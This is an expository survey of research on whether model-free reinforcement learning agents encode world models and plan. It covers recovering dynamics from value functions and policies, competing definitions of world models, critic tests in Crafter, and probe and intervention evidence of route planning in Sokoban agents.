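Now suppose the agent also learns values for a second goal, B, which is one step from x and three steps from y.

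| | Action leads to x | Action leads to y |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the action for goal A | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Value of the action for goal B | 0.9 | 0.729 |

The values for B distinguish cell x from cell y. Learning values for A with a different discount would not have helped, because x and y are equally far from A. Letcher and colleagues prove more generally that some environments with as few as four states have dynamics that cannot be determined from the values for any single reward function, even when those values are known for every policy and every discount.

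### Working back from values to transitions

Letcher and colleagues study agents that learn a separate set of action values for each of several goals, where a goal is any reward function. They start from the Bellman equation, the relation that temporal-difference learning tries to satisfy. An action's value for goal g is the average, over the states it might lead to, of what it is worth to arrive there:

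Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) M(s′,g), where M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

For a single state and action, this gives one equation per goal, and together they form a matrix equation:

MP = Q

Here M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state, P lists the probabilities of those next states, and Q lists the action's values for the goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds Q in an environment that determines P, whereas Letcher and colleagues take Q as given and solve for P.

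If the action always leads to the same place, P contains a single 1, and Q must equal one of the columns of M. In the example, these are the columns of the table above, and an agent that stores 0.81 for A and 0.9 for B matches the column for x. One goal is enough if no two columns are the same. This holds for almost every reward function, because exact ties would have probability zero if the reward for each state were chosen at random. The usual reward for a maze, zero everywhere except at the goal, is an exception.

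An action's results are harder to infer from its values when they are uncertain. Suppose the agent stores 0.81 for goal A and 0.8145 for goal B. The action might lead to x and y equally often, since 0.8145 is halfway between their values for B, 0.9 and 0.729. But if a third cell, z, is two steps from both goals, the action might instead lead to z 95% of the time and to x 5% of the time, which gives the same two values. A third goal, one step from z and three from x and y, would distinguish the two cases, because the action would be worth 0.729 for that goal in the first and about 0.891 in the second.

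In general there are as many unknown probabilities as states, so the guarantee for stochastic environments requires at least as many goals as states. Fewer are needed if each action can lead to only a few states. If an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 suitable goals are enough when those states are already known, and 2N − 1 are enough when they aren't.

*P*-learning is Letcher and colleagues' method for finding the solution. Q-learning holds the environment fixed and adjusts the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation, whereas P-learning holds the values fixed and adjusts a candidate model. In a finite environment, the update is

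P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

Suppose we first guess that the action leads to x or y with equal probability, while the agent's values are 0.81 for A and 0.9 for B. The guess predicts 0.81 for A, which is right, and 0.8145 for B, which is 0.0855 too low. With a step size α of 0.5, the update raises the entry for x to about 0.538 and the entry for y to about 0.531. The entry for x rises more because x is worth more for B. The entries now add up to more than 1, so the model predicts too high a value for A, and the next update also corrects for this. After many updates, the entry for x approaches 1 and the entry for y approaches 0.

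If the agent has values only for A, the same starting guess already predicts them perfectly, so it never changes. Letcher and colleagues prove that P-learning converges to the solution closest to the starting guess. Where the values don't determine the dynamics, the extracted model therefore reflects the researcher's starting guess.

Errors in the values can also lead to the wrong model. If the agent stored 0.8 for B when the action really led to x, the method would pick y, because 0.8 is closer to 0.729 than to 0.9. Letcher and colleagues prove that recovery is exact in deterministic environments when the errors are small compared with the gaps between columns.

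### Models recovered from trained agents

FourRooms is a grid of 68 open cells, divided into four rooms connected by gaps in the walls. Letcher and colleagues used a form of Q-learning to train networks on three versions of this grid. They then extracted a model from each network's values and used the model to plan routes for two new tasks, which also involved cells to avoid.

| Version | Result of a move | Training goals | Return on the new tasks |
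|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | the chosen direction | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | the chosen direction half the time, otherwise a turn to one side | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | the chosen direction, except that four cells send the agent to a random place in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

The results for one and four goals rely on extra help. In the deterministic version, the researchers subtracted a different random number from the reward in every cell. These numbers help identify each cell, and an agent trained in the ordinary way to reach one goal would not have them. In the windy version, the researchers built into the extraction method the fact that a move could lead only to an adjacent cell or leave the agent where it was. The teleporting result is more impressive because it used 20 goals, well below the 68 that the theory requires for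 a guarantee.

They also tested environments with continuous states, where their theory usually requires goals covering the whole space. In one, Reacher, they trained a simulated arm with two joints to bring its fingertip to any of four points, then extracted a model of how its joint angles and speeds change. Policies trained entirely inside this model did nearly as well as possible on three new tasks. These were reaching a point twice as far away, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds. None of the training rewards had depended directly on speed.

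The agent's values were not very accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that P-learning relies on the values being consistent with each other, which they can be even when they are wrong. If every value in the two-goal example were 10% too low, the action's value for B would be 0.81 and the column for x would also contain 0.81, so the match would still be correct.

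Another possible reason is the form of the extracted model, which predicts the next state by adding a learned change to the present one. Before any learning, it predicts that the arm will hardly move, which may be nearly right over one short time step. The error of that initial prediction would be a useful baseline. The planning results are stronger evidence, because a model that predicts almost no movement could not be used to plan one.

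Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned more reward in Reacher also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. A network with better value estimates would both earn more reward and give P-learning better data, so the correlation doesn't show that a better model made the agents perform better.

In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb out of it. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four speeds, then extracted a model of the environment from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the models also share most of their errors, and a simpler explanation is that these errors come from the extraction method,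 which was the same for both. Extracting a model from an untrained agent, or with a different kind of network, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Recovering a model from behaviour

P-learning requires access to an agent's value estimates, which a policy-gradient agent doesn't have. But its choices may be enough to recover the environment's dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the dynamics can be calculated from the policy of any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals.

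Their proof has the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a jammed door with some unknown probability, and the robot will push it ten times. We ask the robot to make the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and it must commit to one of these goals with its first action. If each push works 70% of the time, a competent robot should choose "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. We can infer from where it switches that the probability is about 0.7, without the robot having to report a probability.

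The theorem has several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its dynamics don't change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, follows a deterministic policy, and takes its goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, or alternatives between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It then follows that the error in each recovered probability P is at most

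√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the bound for a transition that happens half the time is about 0.24 when the agent can handle sequences of 11 steps and about 0.07 when it can handle 101. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. So even when an agent is very capable, it may be impossible to tell from its policy whether a rare event can happen.

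Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve on the next step. Such an agent must pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't need to represent how likely each action is to succeed. It would make the same choice between two actions whether their chances of success were 60% and 40% or 90% and 10%.

The theorem requires agents to be competent at many goals. According to Letcher and colleagues, the number of goals is the length of the sequences times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which comes to 184,960 for FourRooms with sequences of ten steps. Richens and colleagues report that their methods also recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the theorem's assumptions. Still, most of the agents considered so far pursue a single reward and don't take a goal as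 an input, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### From derivable to represented

Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a model, and Letcher and colleagues use the same phrase for values. The phrase describes what someone could calculate from the policy or values. Showing that the agent represents the dynamics requires a further argument.

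Many road atlases include a chart of the distances between towns. With enough distances, a reader could work out roughly where the towns are. But a driver who uses the chart only to see which of two towns is nearer does not use their positions. The chart would be just as useful to this driver if no flat map could match the distances.

An agent with values for several goals is in a similar position to the driver. When it pursues B, it picks the available action with the highest value for B. It doesn't combine its values for A and B to find out where an action leads. The P-learning program does combine them, but it also needs the reward functions, which a trained agent usually doesn't store. The Reacher agent had no way to aim for a particular joint speed, so the researchers had to train new policies inside the extracted model. A separate program therefore supplied much of this ability, which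 Letcher and colleagues call a hidden capability of the agent.

Theories that tie content to use therefore imply that the values represent expected reward but not transitions. Cummins could disagree, because he allows for content that a system can't yet exploit. But the fact that the values determine the transitions is not enough to show that they represent them, so he would need another reason. The axioms of geometry determine its theorems, but someone who has learned the axioms may never have thought of most of the theorems.

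Errors in an agent's values are also hard to interpret. Suppose the action leads to x, which the agent correctly values at 1 for goal B, but the agent's value for the action is 0.729 when it should be 0.9. A researcher using P-learning would conclude that the agent believes the action leads to y. But the same value would be correct if the action led to x and carried a penalty of 0.171, since 0.9 − 0.171 = 0.729. The agent may also not have finished learning. P-learning attributes the error to the dynamics because the researcher has fixed the rewards in advance, and nothing in the agent supports that explanation over the others. Letcher and colleagues describe the recovered model as one possible belief, and say that talk of beliefs is informal.

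There is a better argument for attributing a model to networks that learn values for many goals. Such a network uses the same weights for every goal, so if it computed where an action leads, it could use the result for all of them. That might be easier than learning each set of values separately. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof that in some environments a circuit for the dynamics can be exponentially smaller than one for the best action values. So training on many goals might favour hidden layers that predict the next state. P-learning can't show whether this happens, because it uses only the network's outputs. Two networks with identical outputs would yield the same model even if only one of them predicted next states internally. To distinguish them, we would need probes and interventions like those researchers have used to look for plans inside networks.

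### What counts as a world model

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the term "world model". Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities whose error has a known limit. They exclude representations of the present state alone, because an agent needs to know what its actions will do to plan with a model.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives a simplified description of the world. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations encode its place on a floor plan. This definition essentially describes a successful probe, with the requirement that both the function and the description be simple. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function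 could produce the same description from the network's input. They leave the effects of actions to future work.

These definitions classify lookup tables differently. Li and colleagues point out that one could write a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, because they are interested in how a system works inside. Richens and colleagues' theorem applies regardless of what is inside the agent, so an enormous table that gave the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in their sense.

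Conversely, some systems with no information about dynamics meet Li and colleagues' definition. Li and colleagues count a single unit that tracks whether a product review is favourable as a model of the writer's state of mind. By the same reasoning, a critic whose output tracked the distance to a goal could qualify, if that distance was not already easy to read from its input. This definition is useful for reporting what a network encodes, but meeting it doesn't show whether the network could predict the result of an action.

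Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a stricter standard. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Its internal states must preserve all the information about the environment's state, and its predictions must agree with what happens. To check the second condition, one can encode the present state and let the model predict the next internal state, or let the environment take its step and then encode the result. A faithful model gives the same answer either way:

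f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

where f is the true transition, r is the encoding, and f̂ is the learned prediction.

They tested three kinds of agent built with such a predictor, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. None solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, and some earned high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps. Success at a task is therefore weak evidence of an accurate model, even in an agent designed to have one. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which concerns agents that succeed at a great many goals.

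In another experiment, they gave a planner the true simulator as its model and then added noise to the simulator's predictions. A probe could still read the present state perfectly, but the predictions and the rewards both got worse. Finding a map of the present state inside a network would satisfy Li and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the network represents the dynamics correctly. A model-free agent has no separate predictor f̂ to test, so applying Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's standard to it would first require finding one among its layers.

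In *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2021), Butlin argues that a representation is a model because of what it represents, and he finds support for this in how artificial intelligence researchers use the word. Many philosophers hold instead that a model differs from other representations in its format, in that its parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the thing it models.

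The corridor agents show the appeal of Butlin's view. A model-based agent might store the entry "right from 2 leads to 3", while a Q-learning agent stores "right from 2 is worth 0.9". Both entries sit in a table with a row for each state and action, but researchers call only the first table a model, because it represents where actions lead. If Butlin is right, a structural match with a maze isn't enough to make a value table a model, and a table can be a model even if it looks nothing like a map.

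His view also allows for cases where values are a model. Suppose an agent has one goal for each cell of a maze, receives a reward of 1 for entering that cell, and uses a discount of 0. The value of an action for a given cell is then exactly the probability that the action leads there. The table of values is therefore a table of transition probabilities, and no inversion is needed to recover them. Training it amounts to training the agent to predict the next state, so calling the agent model-free would be only a choice of terminology.

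With a higher discount factor, the values mix the next state with later ones. They still reflect where the agent will go and how soon, but each entry no longer gives the result of a single action. An agent with one goal, like the one in the original example, is at the other extreme, since its value of 0.81 is compatible with x and y. Whether values amount to a model can therefore depend on how many goals the agent has and how far ahead it looks, as well as on the learning rule.

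### Editing states in Crafter

An agent trained on a single reward function is the harder case. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, claim to have found a world model in the critic of such an agent. They trained the agent with PPO on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which it gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. It receives a reward of 1 for each of 22 achievements the first time it completes that achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It sees only its surroundings, its inventory and its levels of health, food, water and energy, and it has no memory of earlier steps.

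Some achievements have prerequisites. The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, and iron only if it has a stone pickaxe. It can eat a plant only when the plant is ripe. Naderi and colleagues tested whether the critic had learned these rules or just associated diamonds with reward. They took states from 10,000 episodes, changed only one or two things in the critic's input, and compared the values it assigned to each version. Before looking at the results, they specified which version of each state should have the highest value.

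The test for diamonds used states from just before the agent collected its first diamond. It compared four versions of each state, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. The critic passed if it gave its highest value to the version with both. The test for iron had the same form, and the test for plants compared a ripe plant with an unripe one.

| Test | States | Passed | Expected from random ranking |
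|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

The critic ranked states far better than chance, as anyone would expect of a trained critic. It would be more informative to know which simpler critics would also pass the test.

Suppose a critic gives every state a value of 1, adds 0.5 if a diamond is in view, and adds 0.2 if the agent has an iron pickaxe. It gives 1.7 to the version with both, 1.5 to the diamond alone, 1.2 to the pickaxe alone and 1 to the version with neither. This critic would pass the diamond test every time, even though it adds the same value for a diamond whether or not the agent can collect it. Passing the test therefore doesn't require the critic to represent how the diamond's value depends on having the pickaxe.

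Naderi and colleagues partly answer this. They found that extra items in the inventory usually lower the critic's values, because a full inventory indicates that the agent has already collected most of the available rewards. When they swapped the inventories between states from early and late in an episode, the later inventory lowered the value of both states in 89.1% of cases. If a pickaxe also lowers the value when there is no diamond, the simple adding critic can't explain the results. A direct test would measure how much the diamond adds to the value with and without the pickaxe.

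Water in view should matter more to a thirsty agent than to one that has just drunk. When the agent's health was low, the presence of water raised the critic's value estimate more at the lowest water level than at the highest in 98.47% of states. The equivalent figure for food was 99.82%. This effect was also larger at low health than at high health in 82.25% of states for water and 83.24% for food. The critic is therefore sensitive to combinations of features, at least in these cases.

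Sensitivity to combinations does not show that the critic knows the environment's dynamics. In every diamond state, the agent was facing the diamond and about to collect it. The reward comes on the next step, so training pushes the critic to give such states a high value. The critic could learn that a diamond in front of an agent with an iron pickaxe means a reward of about 1 without encoding what the action does to the diamond, the inventory or the map. The plant test requires even less, since a single feature, the fruit on the plant, separates the two versions. The critic's performance on these tests also rose as the agent became successful at the corresponding achievements, as one would expect if the critic learned the combinations from the rewards they brought.

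Naderi and colleagues report an exception that supports this interpretation. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, and it collects stone in every episode. Yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. These values may be correct, because only the first piece of stone brings a reward, and an agent without a pickaxe is usually at the beginning of an episode, with most of its rewards still to come. The rule about stone is part of the game's dynamics, just like the rule about diamonds, but it has little effect on future reward once the agent has its tools, so it isn't apparent from the values.

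Value equivalence applies here too, because many different sets of rules would give the same values in the states that the agent visits. Letcher and colleagues' guarantees don't apply, because the critic has one reward function, outputs one number and observes only part of the environment. The study also examined the critic of only one trained agent, so the large numbers of states don't show how often other agents would learn the same combinations.

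A harder test would use situations whose value depends on several steps. The researchers excluded 3,281 states from the iron test because the agent had the materials to make another stone pickaxe. If the agent loses its pickaxe in one of these states and a table is nearby, it can make a new one and then collect the iron. A critic that reflected these rules should therefore lower its value estimate only slightly when the pickaxe disappears, but much more if the table disappears too. The critic could still have learned this particular combination from experience. To rule that out, researchers would have to keep the combination out of training, let the agent learn each rule separately, and then check whether the critic's estimate was right the first time the rules applied together.

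## Planning in agents trained without a model

One way for a network to value an unfamiliar situation correctly would be to work out what the agent could do next and where that would lead. An agent that does this in order to choose its next action is planning. More exactly, planning means selecting an action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. (Researchers call this decision-time planning, to distinguish it from the extra practice that Dyna-Q gets from its model while it learns.)

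Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues break this definition into three conditions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A network that meets these conditions would need activations that represent actions the agent hasn't yet taken. It would also need a process that changes those activations when the actions would turn out badly, and the activations would have to affect its output.

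Most definitions in reinforcement learning also require an explicit model of the environment, like the one MuZero uses. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because it would rule out planning in model-free agents by definition. "Model-free" describes only how an agent was trained, not what its network computes. In some games, a network might earn high returns either by predicting where things will end up or by using many rules of thumb.

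### An agent that plays better with time to think

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a single bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Suppose a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target brings an immediate reward of 1 but blocks the corridor. The agent has to push the box out of the way instead and come back to it later.

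*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a model-free agent, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), that is unusually good at this game. The standard version has three recurrent layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates each square's numbers mainly from those of the same square and its neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere. The network runs three rounds of updates, called ticks, before each move. It then outputs action probabilities and a value estimate, and it learns by an ordinary actor-critic method.

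Guez and colleagues thought the agent's behaviour looked like planning. The agent learned from relatively little data and could solve levels with more boxes than it had seen in training. It also did better when the experimenters made it wait at the start of a level while its network kept computing. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that showing the network the first observation ten times before the agent moved improved its success rate by 4.7%.

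Extra time would help any network that needs several rounds of computation, whether or not it considers future actions. The behaviour was therefore a good reason to look inside the network, but the network could still have been following complicated rules of thumb rather than planning.

### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps on levels with an 8 by 8 board and four boxes. It solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before. They guessed that it would store a plan square by square, and defined two concepts that such a plan might use:

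- the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it won't do so again in the episode
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never"

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row, its target is on square 3, and the agent is about to push it straight there. The second concept gives "right" for squares 1 and 2 and "never" for square 3. After the first push, square 1 also becomes "never", unless another box will pass through it later.

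The researchers fitted linear probes to predict these labels from the numbers that a layer holds for one square, or for a 3 by 3 block of squares. As a baseline, they fitted the same kinds of probe to the raw observation. Because most squares have the label "never", they used an F1 score instead of raw accuracy. This score is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and seldom applies that label wrongly. They averaged the scores for the five labels, which gives these results across the three layers:

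| Probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| one square of the network | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| one square of the observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the network | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the observation | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The network's activations at a single square therefore predict quite accurately what will happen there, perhaps many moves later. However, the one-square baseline is easy to beat because it uses only the square's current contents. An untrained copy of the network would be a harder comparison. Probes of versions of the agent saved during training partly make up for the lack of one. They show that most of the information appeared early in training, with slight improvement afterwards.

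Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores an ordered list of its coming moves. They trained larger probes, which took a whole layer as input, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes of the observation, which suggests that the agent has no such list, at least in a form a linear probe can read. Its plan is more like a set of directions, each tied to a location.

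### How the plan changes before a move

Drawing the probe's output for every square shows the plan at each tick. In Bush and colleagues' examples, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet, and several grow at once. In one level, the plan at first took a box down a corridor to a nearby target. This short route was impossible because the box would have blocked the agent's way to the square from which it needed to push next. Over the following ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked.

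The researchers chose these examples, and designed the levels to make the plans easy to see. They also measured the change over 1,000 ordinary episodes by holding the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions became more accurate over these ticks. Accuracy here means how well the predictions match what the agent went on to do, though Bush and colleagues take it as a measure of how good the plan is. An agent that settled on a bad plan and carried it out would also score well. Since this agent solves nearly every ordinary level, accuracy and plan quality probably agree most of the time.

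Levels with a blocked corridor provide a clearer test. If the network extends a route a few squares at a time from the far end of the corridor, it should need more time when the corridor is longer, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps with a corridor of 2 squares, two with a corridor of 10, and three with a corridor of 14. In the longest corridors, the arrows at first led the agent to push the near box onto its target, but they changed once the route from the far end had reached the entrance. A rule of thumb such as "don't block corridors" would not obviously need more time for longer ones.

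### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for a label to the network's activations at a square. They designed levels in which the agent could reach a group of boxes by a short or a long path, and others in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. The researchers labeled the squares of the short option "never" and the first square of the long option with the direction of travel along it. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level using the long option.

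| What they redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| the agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| the agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though some were far more successful than others. Disturbing the short path may sometimes be enough to send the agent elsewhere. Success fell when the researchers stopped marking the short option and only encouraged the long one, and it fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The results for boxes in the third layer are the most convincing, because random directions rarely worked there.

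In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed to follow the long option. The researchers had marked only its first square, so the network had filled in the rest. This is hard to explain if the arrows are only a by-product of a decision made elsewhere.

Interventions could also replace thinking time. On 200 levels with a corridor to keep clear, the agent failed every time if it had to move immediately. Adding an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box aside, enabled it to solve some of these levels, though how often depended on the layer. In the second layer, for example, the arrow for the agent worked very well, but the arrow for the box was no better than a random direction.

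### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to explain how the weights produce these plans. They studied another DRC network with three layers and three ticks, trained for two billion steps on images of the board. Each layer holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square. They inspected all 96 channels and found that they could interpret many of them without a probe. For instance, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down.

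Researchers labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which carry the future movements of boxes or of the agent. To check the labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6% when applied to all the path channels, by 41.3% when applied to 37 path channels chosen at random, and by 10.5% when applied to the 37 other channels.

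The weights that connect these channels form small grids called kernels, some of which extend a path. If the channel for pushing right is active on square 1, a forward kernel makes it active on square 2 at the next update, and then on square 3. This matches the game, because a box pushed right from square 1 lands on square 2, where the next push begins. Backward kernels work in the opposite direction, starting from a target. Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which allows a route to turn a corner, but they are weaker, so straight routes are favoured.

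Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a path from growing. The same kernels can carry this negative activity back along a path that has hit a wall, erasing its last few squares so that another route can replace it. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found moments in 512 levels when part of a path faded just after a neighbouring square had become negative, and made the negative value positive. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, but in only 48.9% in channels for nearer pushes, perhaps because negative activity has other uses there. One such use is to choose between routes, since the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until the strongest dominates.

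The network has separate channels for near and distant pushes, so it can represent a plan in which two boxes pass through the same square in different directions. A map with one arrow per square could not show both pushes. The network holds the later push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term channel once the first box has gone.

This account also explains why the agent usually takes the shortest route. Shorter paths tend to win because they connect first, not because the network gives longer paths a lower value to reflect the small penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly complete routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The preference for short routes therefore results from how the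 paths grow, and no activation has to represent their length.

Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the channels. They also could not explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its choice of route. They found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, but all of these had the same design and played the same game.

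Knowing how the network works helped researchers repair it. The original network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15, because activity faded along longer paths. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

The network meets the three conditions for planning, though activity spreading from two ends until it meets may seem too simple to qualify. The network holds several possible routes, extends them according to where pushes would move a box, removes those that run into obstacles, and acts on one that remains. Its evaluation is crude and mostly concerns whether a route is possible. It doesn't seem to generate a series of future boards and compare them, as a chess program does.

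### Evidence beyond one design and one game

The DRC's design suits Sokoban because its internal state has a position for every square and updates it from neighbouring squares, much as the game's rules do. Bush and colleagues found the same two concepts in a DRC with nine layers and only one tick per move, so repeated ticks are not essential. They also report preliminary evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

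Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, provide a check on the original results. They gave a group of language-model agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it formed internal plans, without showing them those results. On average the group recovered 8.33 of 11 findings. It did well at finding probes but struggled with interventions, and it did not discover that the plans grow from both ends. The kernels described by Taufeeque and colleagues are direct evidence that they do, and the group's failure to find this is not evidence against it. Neither study is fully independent of the original, which shares an author with each: Chung with the later check and Adrià Garriga-Alonso with the work on kernels.

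Unlike agents whose grid of memory cells matches the puzzle they solve, the foraging agents studied by Simmons-Edler and colleagues have a recurrent layer with no built-in correspondence to their arena. The researchers modelled how trained agents chose which food patch to revisit, using the situation 50 steps before the agent ate there. The agents tended to return to patches where they had eaten less and met fewer predators. Replacing the recurrent layer with one that had no memory made the agents much worse at the task.

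Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this planning-like behaviour, and propose to measure how far ahead an agent plans by how far ahead its position can be decoded from its hidden state. But a future position can be predictable without a plan, as a train's is from its speed and track. An agent that remembers its patches and has learned to head for quiet ones with plenty of food would also be predictable, and would make the same choices without considering alternatives. To show planning by the definition used for Sokoban, one would need to find that the agent represents patches it considered but didn't choose, show that it rejected one because of where the journey would lead, and change its destination by editing its representation of a candidate.

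### Routes, forecasts and instructions

The Sokoban arrows concern both the environment and the agent's own actions. Some represent the agent's next step, while others represent the path of a pushed box, which also depends on what the agent does. The network encodes the general rules of the game separately, in its kernels, whose weights reflect the fact that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent has learned an "implicit" model of its environment. The network itself uses information about the effects of its actions each time it extends a path, whereas in P-learning a researcher's program had to combine the agent's values to obtain those effects.

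It is less clear what would make an arrow wrong. The researchers trained the probes on the agent's later behaviour, which suggests that arrows forecast what the agent will do. But an arrow could also mean that a box can move that way, or that this is the best way to move it. Three experiments by Bush and colleagues help separate these readings.

In one experiment, researchers removed the agent from the board. The arrows still linked boxes to targets, at least for a time. They were correct as possible routes but false as forecasts, because no box was going to move. In another, a wall appeared across a planned route. The old arrows were then wrong under every interpretation, and the network replaced them. In the third, a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut. The network sometimes kept the old route, which was still possible and still predicted what the agent did, so the arrows were wrong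 only if read as showing the best route.

In these cases, an arrow is better read as "a possible route for this box" than as "what I will do". The interventions show that arrows also direct behaviour, since adding one can make the agent push a box that way. An arrow may therefore have both descriptive and directive content, like the honeybee's dance. Forecasts of the agent's behaviour are correct because the agent generally follows its routes.

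These arrows are a stronger case for representation than a single value, because two routes of equal length can have the same value but have arrows on different squares. The network also uses the relations between squares, since its kernels extend a path from each square to the next. The corridor agent did not use the order of its entries in this way when it acted.

The network can also correct a wrong plan while its weights stay fixed. When a planned Sokoban route runs into a wall, the network revises the route before any reward arrives. An ordinary critic's estimate also changes within an episode when its input changes, but only the training program corrects how the critic makes that estimate. The network's ability to revise its plan suggests one way to extend Buckner's forward-looking theory, which otherwise attributes no content to a network whose weights are fixed. However, the revision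 corrects only the current plan, not the kernels.

Ramsey's worry about relays is also weaker here. A detector responds to something present, but the push that an arrow stands for has not happened yet and may never happen. A sceptic can correctly reply that every activation is still an effect of the present board, passed on from square to square, and that the agent's moves can be explained by the kernels without mentioning routes. But it would be difficult to explain why some patterns of activity lead to success, and why the network erases others, without mentioning where the boxes can go.

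Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the critic in this network estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If they are right, the value summarizes the plan without specifying which boxes the agent will push or where it will push them.

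## How attributions of content go wrong

Probes, interventions and a partial account of the weights support the claim that the Sokoban network represents routes. Researchers often have less evidence when they say what an agent represents. They may have only the name of a variable, the reward they chose, or what the agent's behaviour looks like.

### Names in the code

A programmer can rename the variable "value" to "x" without changing how the agent trains or acts, because the name only records what the programmer meant the number to be. What the number tracks depends on the training target and on which input features were enough to match it.

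In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the right-hand end. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin. If the bonus is 1, the correct value at any moment is the discounted probability of finishing the level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained PPO networks on different numbers of levels. Two networks trained on 100 levels finished more than 99.9% of those levels, but only 62% and 64% of new ones. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly along each level and depended on background objects irrelevant to the task. The researchers suggest that the network had memorised how many steps were left.

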